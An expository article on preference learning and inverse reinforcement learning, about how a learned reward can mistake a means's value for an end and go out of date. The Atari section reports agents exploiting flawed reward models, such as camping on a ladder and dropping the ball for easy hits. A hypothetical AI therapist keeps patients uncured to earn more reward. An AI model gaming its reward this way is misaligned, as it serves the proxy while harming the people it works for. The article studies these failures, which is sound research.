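# Detecting When a Learned Instrumental Preference No Longer Serves Its End

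## How a learned preference for a means can go out of date

An end, or terminal goal, is something a person wants for its own sake. A means, or instrumental goal, is something a person wants because it leads to an end. Money is a means for most people, who want it for what it buys. The link is the causal relation in the world by which a means produces its end. For example, banknotes buy bread because shops accept them. If shops stop accepting them, the link breaks, and the notes no longer help people get bread even though they still want it.

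A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer, from recorded behaviour, a numerical account of the goals that would explain it. Developers train chat assistants with another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often compare two outputs of a system, and developers fit the account of those people's goals to the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people can give such feedback more easily than demonstrations and need not be good at the task themselves.

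Either kind of learner can learn that people value money without learning what they want it for. This may do little harm while money still gets people what they want. Once it no longer does, the system keeps pursuing money, and nothing in its record of past choices gives it a reason to stop.

### Reward and value

Researchers usually describe such problems with a Markov decision process, a simple model of acting over time. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is what the person or system does in it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Reward is a number for how good a state is in itself. Value is the reward to expect from a state onward, including what the state leads to later. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines value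 as an expected sum, which in slightly simplified notation is:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here s is the current state, R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the reward after that, and E is the average over possible outcomes under a given policy. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

A means can have high value even if it earns no reward. The same chapter warns designers against rewarding means. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that earns it for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game. A preference learner can end up rewarding means even if the designer makes no mistake, by treating value as if it were reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) calls this error conflation.

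### A token, a snack and a meal

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a token and a snack worth 3. The token has no worth in itself, but the person can exchange it at the next step for a meal worth 10, and the exchange succeeds with probability 0.95. The token's reward is therefore 0, and its value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Then something changes at the exchange counter, and the probability of success falls to 0.10. The token's value drops to 1, although the person likes the meal and the snack exactly as much as before.

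A learner could store what it found as one number (the token is worth 9.5) or as two (the meal is worth 10, and a token gets a meal 95 times in 100). Before the change, both records lead to the same choices. Afterwards, a learner with two numbers can watch a few exchanges and correct how often a token gets a meal, but a learner with one number has no separate record of this to correct. If it chooses on the person's behalf, it keeps picking the token, each time giving up a snack worth 3 for a token now worth 1.

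The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes instrumental value as a shortcut. A planner who knows that B usually leads to C can aim at B without working out the whole chain each time. The shortcut works only where that regularity holds, and a planner sometimes has to "toss away the cached value" and recompute the consequences.

### The noisy choice rule

Real people do not pick the better option every time. The standard model of this makes the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other, proportional to the difference in value:

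log [P(token) / P(snack)] = (V(token) − V(snack)) / 2

The 2 is the noise parameter, and a larger value brings choices closer to 50/50. Before the change, the log-odds of taking the token are 6.5 / 2 = 3.25, so the person takes it about 96% of the time. After the change, a person who knows about it has log-odds of −2 / 2 = −1 and takes the token about 27% of the time.

The rule is called softmax or Boltzmann rationality, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out conditions under which it is the only reasonable rule. The main condition is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their difference in value, regardless of what other options are available. With three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. The differences in value add while the ratios multiply, and if better options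 must also be more likely, only an exponential function fits. The argument needs at least three options, and Pitis offers it as a standard for how an agent should choose, so it only indirectly supports the rule as a description of people.

The rule also fails when an option is duplicated. If the person is offered a second, identical token after the change, the rule raises the tokens' combined share from 27% to 42%, even though the menu holds nothing new. A learner that does not recognise duplicates could mistake the effect of the extra token for a stronger preference.

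A person's choices determine only the ratio of values to noise, so values of 19 and 6 with a noise of 4 produce the same behaviour as values of 9.5 and 3 with a noise of 2. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat the noise parameter as fixed, and proposes varying it. If the person only becomes more careless, a learner with a fixed parameter will infer that the difference in value has shrunk. Under the choice rule, however, more noise can only lower the token's share from 96% towards 50%, never below it. A share of 27% therefore means that the person now values the other option more than the token.

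### Four changes that can look alike

A reversal alone doesn't show which of four events occurred: the link between means and end broke, the end changed, a belief became outdated, or the link still holds but situations arise more or less often than before. Most early work could not address this question because, as *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) observed, the vast majority of it assumed that people's revealed preferences stay the same over time. The table illustrates each event with the numbers from the example.

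| Event | Chance the exchange succeeds | Person's estimate of that chance | Worth of the meal | Share choosing token over snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 96% |
| Broken link, which the person has noticed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 27% |
| Changed end | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 27% |
| Outdated belief | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10 | 96% |
| Different mix of situations | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 96% |

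When the link between the token and the meal breaks, the learner should lower the token's value to 1 and leave the meal's value at 10. The learner still wants the meal, so it is now worth looking for another way to get it, such as paying cash.

A changed end calls for the opposite correction. If the person no longer wants the meal but the exchange still works, the learner should lower the value of the meal and of everything that leads to it, including cash. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases by letting the reward function change over time, whereas existing techniques assume it is fixed. Whether a system should then serve the old preferences or the new ones is a question the token example does not raise. The question is harder when the system helped cause the change, and the paper shows that common training practices can reward a system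 for influencing what its users want.

When a person's belief is outdated, the token no longer serves their end, but they don't know it yet and keep choosing as before. The learner should keep predicting the token at 96% but stop treating those choices as evidence that the token serves the person. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate a person's goal together with how the person imagines the world works, since actions that look wrong in the real world may be close to the best ones in the imagined world. Their method inferred people's intentions more accurately in simulations and a study with 12 participants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had earlier inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases together, and found that a few actions often fail to single out one set of preferences.

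An outdated belief can last a long time. Suppose someone remembers 20 old exchanges, 19 of them successful, and gives every exchange equal weight. Under the new odds, this person needs about 65 more exchanges before their estimated chance of success falls to 0.30, the point at which the token and the snack seem equally good. A learner that watches only choices has to wait for the person to find out, which adds to the detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A learner that also watches the exchanges can detect the change before the person does.

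Even then, the choices of someone who is still learning carry limited information. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied an observer who sees only the actions of a person learning by trial and error. Suppose the observer can assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. Predicting that the person's last action is the best one then works well in the long run, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. In the token example, the observer would learn that the snack is now the better choice but might not learn by how much. The observer can learn the sizes of the rewards from how often the person makes each choice if the person follows the noisy choice rule with estimates that converge on the truth.

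A learned preference should not change just because the mix of situations does. Suppose the person sometimes faces another choice, between the token and a dinner worth 12, and takes the token 22% of the time. The token's overall share is 89% if nine choices in ten are against the snack, but 30% if only one in ten is. A learner that pools all choices would estimate a large drop in the appeal of tokens. One that tracks the alternatives would leave each preference unchanged and revise only its forecast of how many tokens the person will need.

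These events can also occur together. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that adapt using the recent experience in their input, sorts changes by the part of the decision process they affect and notes that deployed systems often face several at once. It focuses on identifying which of the accumulated evidence has become unreliable. When the link breaks, old records of exchanges become unreliable, but old records of the person choosing between meals are still good. When the end changes, the records of meal choices become unreliable and the records of exchanges are still good. Discarding all the old data is safe in both cases, but it wastes the records that are still good.

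### When beliefs change and ends do not

The difference between a broken link and a changed end has a precise counterpart in logic. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* begins with someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. The paper uses two rankings of complete states of the world, one by how plausible the states are and one by how much the person likes them. The person likes eating fresh sushi best, then not eating, then eating bad sushi. The news doesn't change that ranking, but the most plausible state in which the person eats is now one with old fish instead of fresh. The preference for eating over not eating comes from comparing the most plausible state in which the person eats with the most plausible state in which they don't, so it reverses.

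The token fits the same pattern. Both before and after the change, the person ranks a token that brings a meal above a snack, and a snack above a token that brings nothing. Only what usually happens to a token has changed. The fit is imperfect because comparing the most plausible states ignores how probable they are. If the exchange succeeded with probability 0.40, failure would be the normal case and the ranking method would favour the snack, even though the token's value would be 4, which is higher than the snack's. The two methods disagree whenever the probability of success is between 0.30 and 0.50. A version that Lang and van der Torre mention in a footnote is better for a learner that works with numbers. In that version, the utilities of consequences stay fixed, and the expected utilities of actions change with the probabilities.

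Lang and van der Torre compare the sushi case with two others. Someone who wants a walk gives it up when it starts to rain. The world has changed, as it does when the link between a means and its end breaks, and the person notices at once. Someone who tires of a favourite mustard has changed in taste, so the end itself has changed. They also examine the principle that preference change implies surprise. Under suitable conditions on how people revise their beliefs, learning something they already took to be normal doesn't change their derived preferences. A learner could therefore look for unexpected news before a reversal as a clue. The clue is fallible because one event can change both beliefs and tastes. Someone made ill by the meal learns something about the kitchen and may also never enjoy the dish again.

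Whether a preference has changed can depend on how the states are described. In the sushi case, preferences over states stay constant if the description includes the freshness of the fish, but change if it includes only eating and not eating. Similarly, if a learner's states leave out whether the exchange works, then when the exchange stops working, the learner has to record a change in what the person wants.

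### Is the line between means and ends sharp?

All of this assumes that means can be distinguished from ends, which philosophers have disputed. Their debate is mostly about what is good, whereas a preference learner deals with what someone wants, but the objections apply to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the traditional argument for the distinction. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. According to the argument, this chain of reasons must end with something that is good in itself.

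John Dewey objected that what is an end in one context is a means in another, so no timeless list of ends exists. Preference learning is compatible with this objection because it only requires an estimate of what this person would still want, at present, if the link were gone. It also works when one thing is both a means and an end. If the person also collects tokens and gets 1 from owning each of them, the token's value falls from 10.5 to 2 when the exchange fails, and the model handles this by giving the token a reward of 1.

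Christine Korsgaard's example of beautifully enamelled frying pans is harder to classify. She suggests that people value some luxurious tools for their own sake, but only on condition that the tools are useful. Suppose a person takes pleasure in owning a token only as long as it works. When the exchange fails, the token's value falls from 10.5 to 1, and the failure has both broken a link and removed an end. A learner can represent this by making the token's reward depend on whether the exchange works. But there is no single right answer to whether the lost pleasure counts as a broken link or a changed end.

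Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative, partly on the ground that nobody could know that a thing had any other kind. The encyclopedia replies that something could be good for its own sake even if we couldn't know that it was. This defends the concept of non-derivative value, but it does little to help a preference learner, which has to estimate a person's ends mostly from their choices and act on that estimate.

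## Why choices alone do not separate means from ends

To get from a person's choices to their ends, a learner needs a model of how people choose. Most work on learning from comparisons uses the model that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made standard. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. The sum of those rewards is the clip's partial return, and the two sums give the predicted choice:

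P(A over B) = exp(Σ r̂ in A) / [exp(Σ r̂ in A) + exp(Σ r̂ in B)]

Here r̂ is the learned reward and r is the person's true reward. The formula is the noisy choice rule with the noise parameter set to 1 and sums of reward in place of the values in the token example. Training adjusts r̂ until the predictions fit the choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent to collect as much r̂ as it can.

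Under this model, nothing that happens after a clip ends can affect the choice. Suppose one clip ends as the person takes the token and another ends as they eat the snack. The token clip has a reward of 0 and the snack clip a reward of 3, so with the earlier noise parameter of 2, the model predicts that the person will prefer the token clip 18% of the time. Someone who knows about the exchange will prefer the token clip 96% of the time. The learner can fit that figure only by giving the token a reward 6.5 higher than the snack's, so if the snack's reward is 3, the token's is 9.5, which is equal to the token's value.

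### What people count when they compare

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two clips of a car. In the first, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because they can foresee the crash in the first.

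They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. When each action has only one possible outcome, regret is the value of the clip's first state, minus the rewards in the clip, minus the value of its last state. The speeding car has high regret because its last state is so much worse than its first. The team collected people's preferences in a simple grid world. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

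Value can also leak into learned reward without any human foresight. On simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that compared only the true rewards inside the clips. With 1,400 such comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true one. They suggested that the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes before high reward, and so guided the agents earlier. Here the leak helped, and designers often add such rewards on purpose to speed up training, which is called reward shaping.

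### When learned reward equals value

Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner can end up learning only the value of states. Their model of the person comes from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), in which people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards along the way plus the value of the clip's final state. The result holds when the learner wrongly assumes that people use partial return, has unlimited data, and sees only comparisons between two single steps from the same starting state. The comparisons must also link every pair of states, directly or through a chain of other states.

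The proof is short. Suppose one clip leads from state s to state a, and the other from s to b. The person scores them r(s) + V(a) and r(s) + V(b), which differ by V(a) − V(b). The learner scores them r̂(s) + r̂(a) and r̂(s) + r̂(b), which differ by r̂(a) − r̂(b). Under the choice rule each difference in score produces its own probability, so a learner that matches the person's choices must have

r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b)

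The chains of comparisons extend this to every pair of states, so the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The constant does not change which policy is best. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proof holds even with unlimited data.

With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward r and value V. Marklund and colleagues describe the mixture by a degree of conflation β, between 0 and 1. The learned reward is (1 − β)r + βV, up to scale and a constant, so β = 1 means the learner has entirely mistaken value for reward. They expect real learned rewards not to follow this formula exactly.

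### The three-state example

The harm from conflating means with ends depends on the environment, and Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how severe it can be. The states are a common state with reward 0, a means with reward −1 and an end with a large reward M. In each state the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the means with probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Moving from the means always reaches the end, and from the end the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also stay at the means indefinitely, receiving a reward of −1 at each step.

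The person wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves spends 1/ε steps in the common state on average, then one step at the means and one at the end. It earns M − 1 per round, which gives an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). An agent that goes to the means and stays there gets the worst possible average, −1. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment.

Their Lemma 4 gives the condition for it. An agent that maximises learned reward will stay at the means if r̂(means) is greater than r̂(common) and also

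r̂(means) > [r̂(common) + ε r̂(end)] / (1 + ε)

The right-hand side is the threshold at which staying put and going round earn the same learned reward per step. It falls as ε falls, because a long wait in the common state makes each round less rewarding.

The table applies Lemma 4 to numbers that are not in the paper. M is 20, and the learned reward is correct except at the means, where it is 1 instead of −1.

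| | ε = 1/10 | ε = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for r̂(means) | 1.82 | 0.39 |
| Learned reward per step from going round | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Learned reward per step from staying at the means | 1 | 1 |
| What the agent does | Pursues the end | Stays at the means for ever |
| True reward per step that the agent earns | 1.58 | −1 |
| Best possible true reward per step | 1.58 | 0.37 |

At ε = 1/10 the error is harmless, and the agent does exactly what the person would want. The agent's behavior switches at ε = 1/19, and at ε = 1/50 the same learned reward is ruinous. Throughout, the person's ends stay the same and the best policy is to always move. The change in the world accounts for the fall from 1.58 to 0.37, and the faulty reward accounts for the further fall to −1.

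The link between the means and the end is also intact in both columns, since moving from the means to the end always works. Only the wait before the next chance has grown. A monitor that checked only the link would therefore miss this failure.

In a variation on the example that covers a broken link, ε stays at 1/10, but the move from the means reaches the end with probability p and otherwise leads back to the common state. The agent then cycles if p is above 10/19, or about 0.53, and stays at the means if p is below that. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.10, as in the token example, the agent's earnings drop from 1.51 per step to −1, although it could still earn 0.09 by moving.

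Before the change, a learned reward of 1 on the means corresponds to a degree of conflation of only about 0.12. Marklund and colleagues show that no fixed degree of conflation β is small enough to be safe in every version of the example, because severe misalignment follows if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², but these bounds are conservative, and the table shows the failure with a much smaller M.

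Complete conflation is easier to catch than slight conflation. If the learned reward equals value, the agent stays at the means whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With M = 20, it stays there for every ε up to about 0.93, so it would fail its first test. An agent with slight conflation could pass every test at ε = 1/10 and fail only after the world changed.

Two features make the example sensitive. First, the end is very rewarding, but the agent can't reach it often. Second, the means has high value and low reward, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The token example lacks the second feature, because the person makes one choice and then either gets the meal or doesn't. So a learner could store the token's full value as reward and still choose well until the exchange failed.

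Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has both features. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer. A system that has learned to treat each short success as an end could keep asking patients to resist for only a minute, since a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work.

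### Stuck at the top of a ladder

In a well-known practical case, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with learned rewards. In one experiment, they froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, and the predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

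In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues report that an agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect learned reward on the ladder repeatedly, but could complete the level only once. Van Roy (2025) credits this case to Christiano and colleagues in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, but their study did not include the game.

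The ladder resembles the means in the three-state example, but it is weaker evidence that human foresight causes conflation. Most labels in the study came from a program that compared true game scores. The frozen models were the best of several runs, and the human-labelled experiments had only one run each, so the labels behind the ladder case were probably synthetic too. Ibarz and colleagues instead suggest that the learned rewards were roughly right over long stretches but badly timed over short ones, which agents could exploit.

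Their experiments with human judges are closer to the theory. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured clips of the agent hitting the ball, which is a means to scoring points. The learned reward then sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

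Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the feedback had stopped. While people or the program kept labelling new clips, bad behaviour soon appeared in the comparisons and lost its reward. This protection depends on judges who can see that the behaviour is no longer useful, and a person who still believed it served its end would go on approving it.

### When the learned reward is an advantage

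Conflating means with ends does not always trap an agent. If people judge clips by regret, a learner that assumes they judge by partial return learns the optimal advantage instead of value. The optimal advantage is the value of taking an action minus the value of the state where the agent takes it. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

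Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that an agent can treat the exact optimal advantage as reward and still find the best policies. They suggest this is why the standard method works so well in practice even though it models people's choices poorly. In the three-state example at ε = 1/10, the agent would receive a reward of −2.58 for each step it stayed at the means, so it would move on. But learned advantages contain errors. If the best action in some state comes out slightly above 0, the agent may find a loop that returns to the same state with a positive total reward, and repeat it.

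They also apply this reading to chat assistants. Developers usually train these systems as if each reply were a complete task, even when the conversation continues. That makes little sense if the learned score is a reward, but it is reasonable if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns.

Even an exact advantage can go out of date. Marklund and Van Roy show that it ranks policies correctly for the dynamics used to calculate it, but other dynamics can give a different ranking. In the token example, the advantage is 0 for taking the token and −6.5 for taking the snack. An agent that stores those two numbers will still take the token after the exchange fails.

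### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the learner use the bootstrapped return too. The learner fits two functions to the person's choices: a reward r for each state and action, and a value V for the state in which a clip ends. V represents what the person expects to follow, and that expectation doesn't have to be correct.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it heads left. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage (the sum of the advantages in a clip) and knows the true layout will conclude that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can instead assign the left edge a high value without giving it any special reward.

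The next table shows whether each learner, given unlimited suitable data, recovers a reward that matches the person's ends. For people who choose by cumulative advantage, we assume the learner has a correct model of the dynamics.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
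| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes, for the current dynamics | Yes, for the current dynamics | Yes, for the current dynamics |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The argument for the bootstrapped return depends on two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between possible long-run futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person imagines clips continuing under some policy and dynamics, possibly wrong, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. In that imagined future, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

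Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some pair of functions r and V accounts for all the person's preferences between clips. In any such pair, r alone gives the person's preferences between futures. The person's false beliefs affect V but change r by no more than a constant.

The test used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls. The other thought it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so placed a high value on every corner. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 squares. The simulated people also followed the assumed choice rule exactly.

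Learning was slower when values were large compared with rewards, because differences in value then outweighed differences in reward. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value of that state cancels out. In the token example, suppose every clip ends with the person back at home. With a noise parameter of 2, the person prefers a successful exchange to eating the snack 97% of the time, but prefers a failed exchange to eating the snack only 18% of the time. They are indifferent between a failed exchange and a clip in which nothing happens. From these choices, a learner can work out that the token is worth nothing without the meal.

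A learner with the right model therefore still needs the right comparisons. If every pair shows single steps from the same starting state, as in the theorem on conflation, the reward of that state cancels and the choices give information only about V. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return would then correctly treat r as unidentified, but it still couldn't infer r. It needs clips that show outcomes, or other information, such as behaviour in an environment with different dynamics.

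The method also requires that people can tell from a clip whether it serves their ends, and that their beliefs about the dynamics stay fixed while they make their choices. Someone who is still learning that the exchange has failed does not meet the second condition. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people as uncertain about the dynamics, so that watching a clip can change what they expect.

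Whether people choose by bootstrapped return is an open question. Knox and colleagues' human data favour regret over partial return, but regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state. Their predictions differ when the clips start in different states, and Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would cover both.

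### Recomputing the value of a means

A learner that stores reward separately can update the token's value with one multiplication. The three-state example takes more work because it has no final step, so value there is the total reward to expect beyond the long-run average, r*. It satisfies the Poisson equation:

V(s) = r(s) − r* + Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

P(s′|s) is the probability of going from state s to state s′ under the best policy. If the learner has r and a current estimate of the dynamics, it can find the best policy and solve for V without asking the person anything.

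In the variation with an unreliable link, the value of the means relative to the common state is 15.1 when the move to the end works 95% of the time, and 0.9 when it works 10% of the time. The reward of the means is −1 in both cases. At 10%, the agent should still move to the end when it can, because even a 10% chance of a reward of 20 outweighs the −1. If the chance fell below 5%, the recalculation would favour staying in the common state. If the agent had stored only the conflated reward, someone would have to repair that reward first.

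The learner should not simply reuse the V it fitted to the person's choices, because that function reflects what the person believed when they made them. It is still useful to keep for comparison with the recalculated V. If the person's choices continue to imply a value of 15.1 for the means while the current dynamics imply 0.9, the person may not have noticed the change, or the learner's estimate of the dynamics may be wrong. More observations of what happens after the means would help show which.

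## What behaviour in a second environment reveals

The failure of the exchange harms a learner that stored the token's value as reward, but it also gives that learner previously unavailable evidence about why a person wanted the token. Someone who wanted it for the meal will mostly stop taking it once they know about the failure, while someone who wanted the token itself will carry on.

### Why one environment is not enough

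Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what a learner could infer about reward if it knew the dynamics and the exact probability of every choice. In their model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, which leads to the noisy choice rule at every step. They proved that the learner can assign any value at all to each state and still find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the person's policy:

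r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here λ is the noise parameter, π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and v gives each state a freely chosen value. The reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability, minus the discounted expected value of the next state, plus the value of the present state.

The formula is a rearrangement of the choice rule. A person's choices depend on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows, so they don't reveal how much each contributes. Before the change, with the snack worth 3 and no discounting, the formula gives the reward for taking a token as 9.5 minus the value of holding one. The token is purely a means if holding it is worth 9.5, because taking it then earns nothing, and it is an end if holding it is worth 0, because taking it then earns 9.5. In either case, or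 any mixture of the two, the person would take the token 96% of the time.

With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers in the reward function undetermined, one for each state.

Later work has extended this result. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the formula to problems with a last step, such as the token example, and narrows the possible rewards by assuming that the true one has a simple structure. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) cover continuous states and actions, and show that behaviour also cannot determine the reward of anything that never happens. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for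 Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers several kinds of feedback and proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous for others. The remaining ambiguity depends on how the possible courses of events in an environment differ from one another, so some environments reveal far more about the reward than others.

All of this matters for predicting what the person will do in a different environment, but not for merely imitating them in the same one. Economists have long worked on the same problem because they too need to make such predictions (Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting from past behaviour). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars were very high and had hardly varied, so there was little record of how people behaved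 under a low tax. Economists estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated the effects of other rates. Such a forecast rests partly on assumptions about the form of the preferences.

### Solving for the token and the meal

When the chance of a successful exchange changes, the learner gets a second equation. Let t be the token's value in itself and m the meal's value. The snack is worth 3 and the noise parameter is 2, as before, and the learner knows both.

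Before: t + 0.95m = 3 + 2 × 3.25 = 9.5

After: t + 0.10m = 3 + 2 × (new log-odds of taking the token)

If the token's share falls to 27%, the new log-odds are −1 and the right-hand side of the second equation is 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.85m = 8.5, so the meal is worth 10 and the token is worth nothing. If the share stays at 96%, the right-hand side is still 9.5, so the meal is worth nothing and the token is worth 9.5. A learner that doesn't know what the snack is worth can still infer from a fall to 27% that the meal is worth 10, but can infer only that the token is worth 3 less than the snack.

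This calculation depends on the size of the person's preference as well as its direction. Suppose the person always took the better option. If they kept taking the token after the change, the learner would know only that t + 0.10m is greater than 3. That is true if the token is an end, but it is also true if the token is worthless in itself and the meal is worth 31. Persistence alone therefore does not prove that something is an end. When the person's choices are noisy, the learner can tell the two cases apart because how often the person takes the snack reflects how much they prefer the token.

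The change also has to be large. With 100 choices before the change and 100 after, the typical error in the estimate of the meal's worth is about 1.4. If the chance of success had fallen only from 0.95 to 0.90, the error would be about 28, because the learner would divide a small and uncertain difference in behaviour by 0.05 instead of 0.85.

### When two environments differ enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. Their formula holds in each environment with that environment's own state values, but the reward is the same in both. Subtracting one environment's formula from the other's removes the reward and leaves one linear equation for each action in each state, with only the state values unknown. If the environments differ enough, either the equations determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both policies. A difference in how heavily the person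 discounts the future can serve the same purpose as a difference in dynamics.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a direct test of whether two environments differ enough for the policies learned in them to determine the reward up to a constant. The test uses a matrix built by placing I − γP for the two environments side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all the actions. Here P contains the probabilities of moving between states under that action, and I is the identity matrix. With n states, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it is one less than the 2n unknown values because the constant remains undetermined. In 100 randomly generated problems with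 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires.

In practice the learner has to estimate the dynamics, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it does. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close it is to failing the test, to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. Here ε is the largest error in any of the estimated transition matrices.

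The token example fails the full test. Suppose it has five states: standing at the counter, holding a token, eating the snack, eating the meal, and being left with nothing after a failed exchange. The last three lead back to the counter. The rank is 6, and the test requires 9. One environment leaves five numbers free, and the second fixes only one of them, the difference in reward between the meal and a failed exchange. The other four just move reward between neighbouring moments, for example from taking the token to holding it. The two equations above gave a complete answer because they assumed that only t and m were unknown. Rolland and colleagues show more generally that a reward is easier to identify when it is restricted to a weighted sum of known features.

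A learner often doesn't need the remaining numbers. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if watching the person in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In the token example, this holds for any third environment that differs only in the chance of a successful exchange. It would not hold if, for example, thieves sometimes stole the token before the person could hold it, because the learner would then need to know whether the person enjoys taking the token or having it.

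### Parts of the world that no action affects

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine the reward up to a single constant if the state includes an exogenous variable. Such a variable, the weather for example, changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state. A learner can add a different constant to the reward for each value of the variable, for instance 100 to every reward on sunny days, without changing any choice.

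This ambiguity can't alter behaviour as long as nobody can control the variable, because the extra 100 arrives whatever the person does. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid world where wind pushed the agent. After observing experts under four distributions of wind, the learner still had not recovered the true reward, but it could train an optimal agent for a distribution it had never seen. Observing more experts added nothing. In a model of a firm whose productivity varied by itself, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the learner could still predict the firm's investments when productivity became far more volatile.

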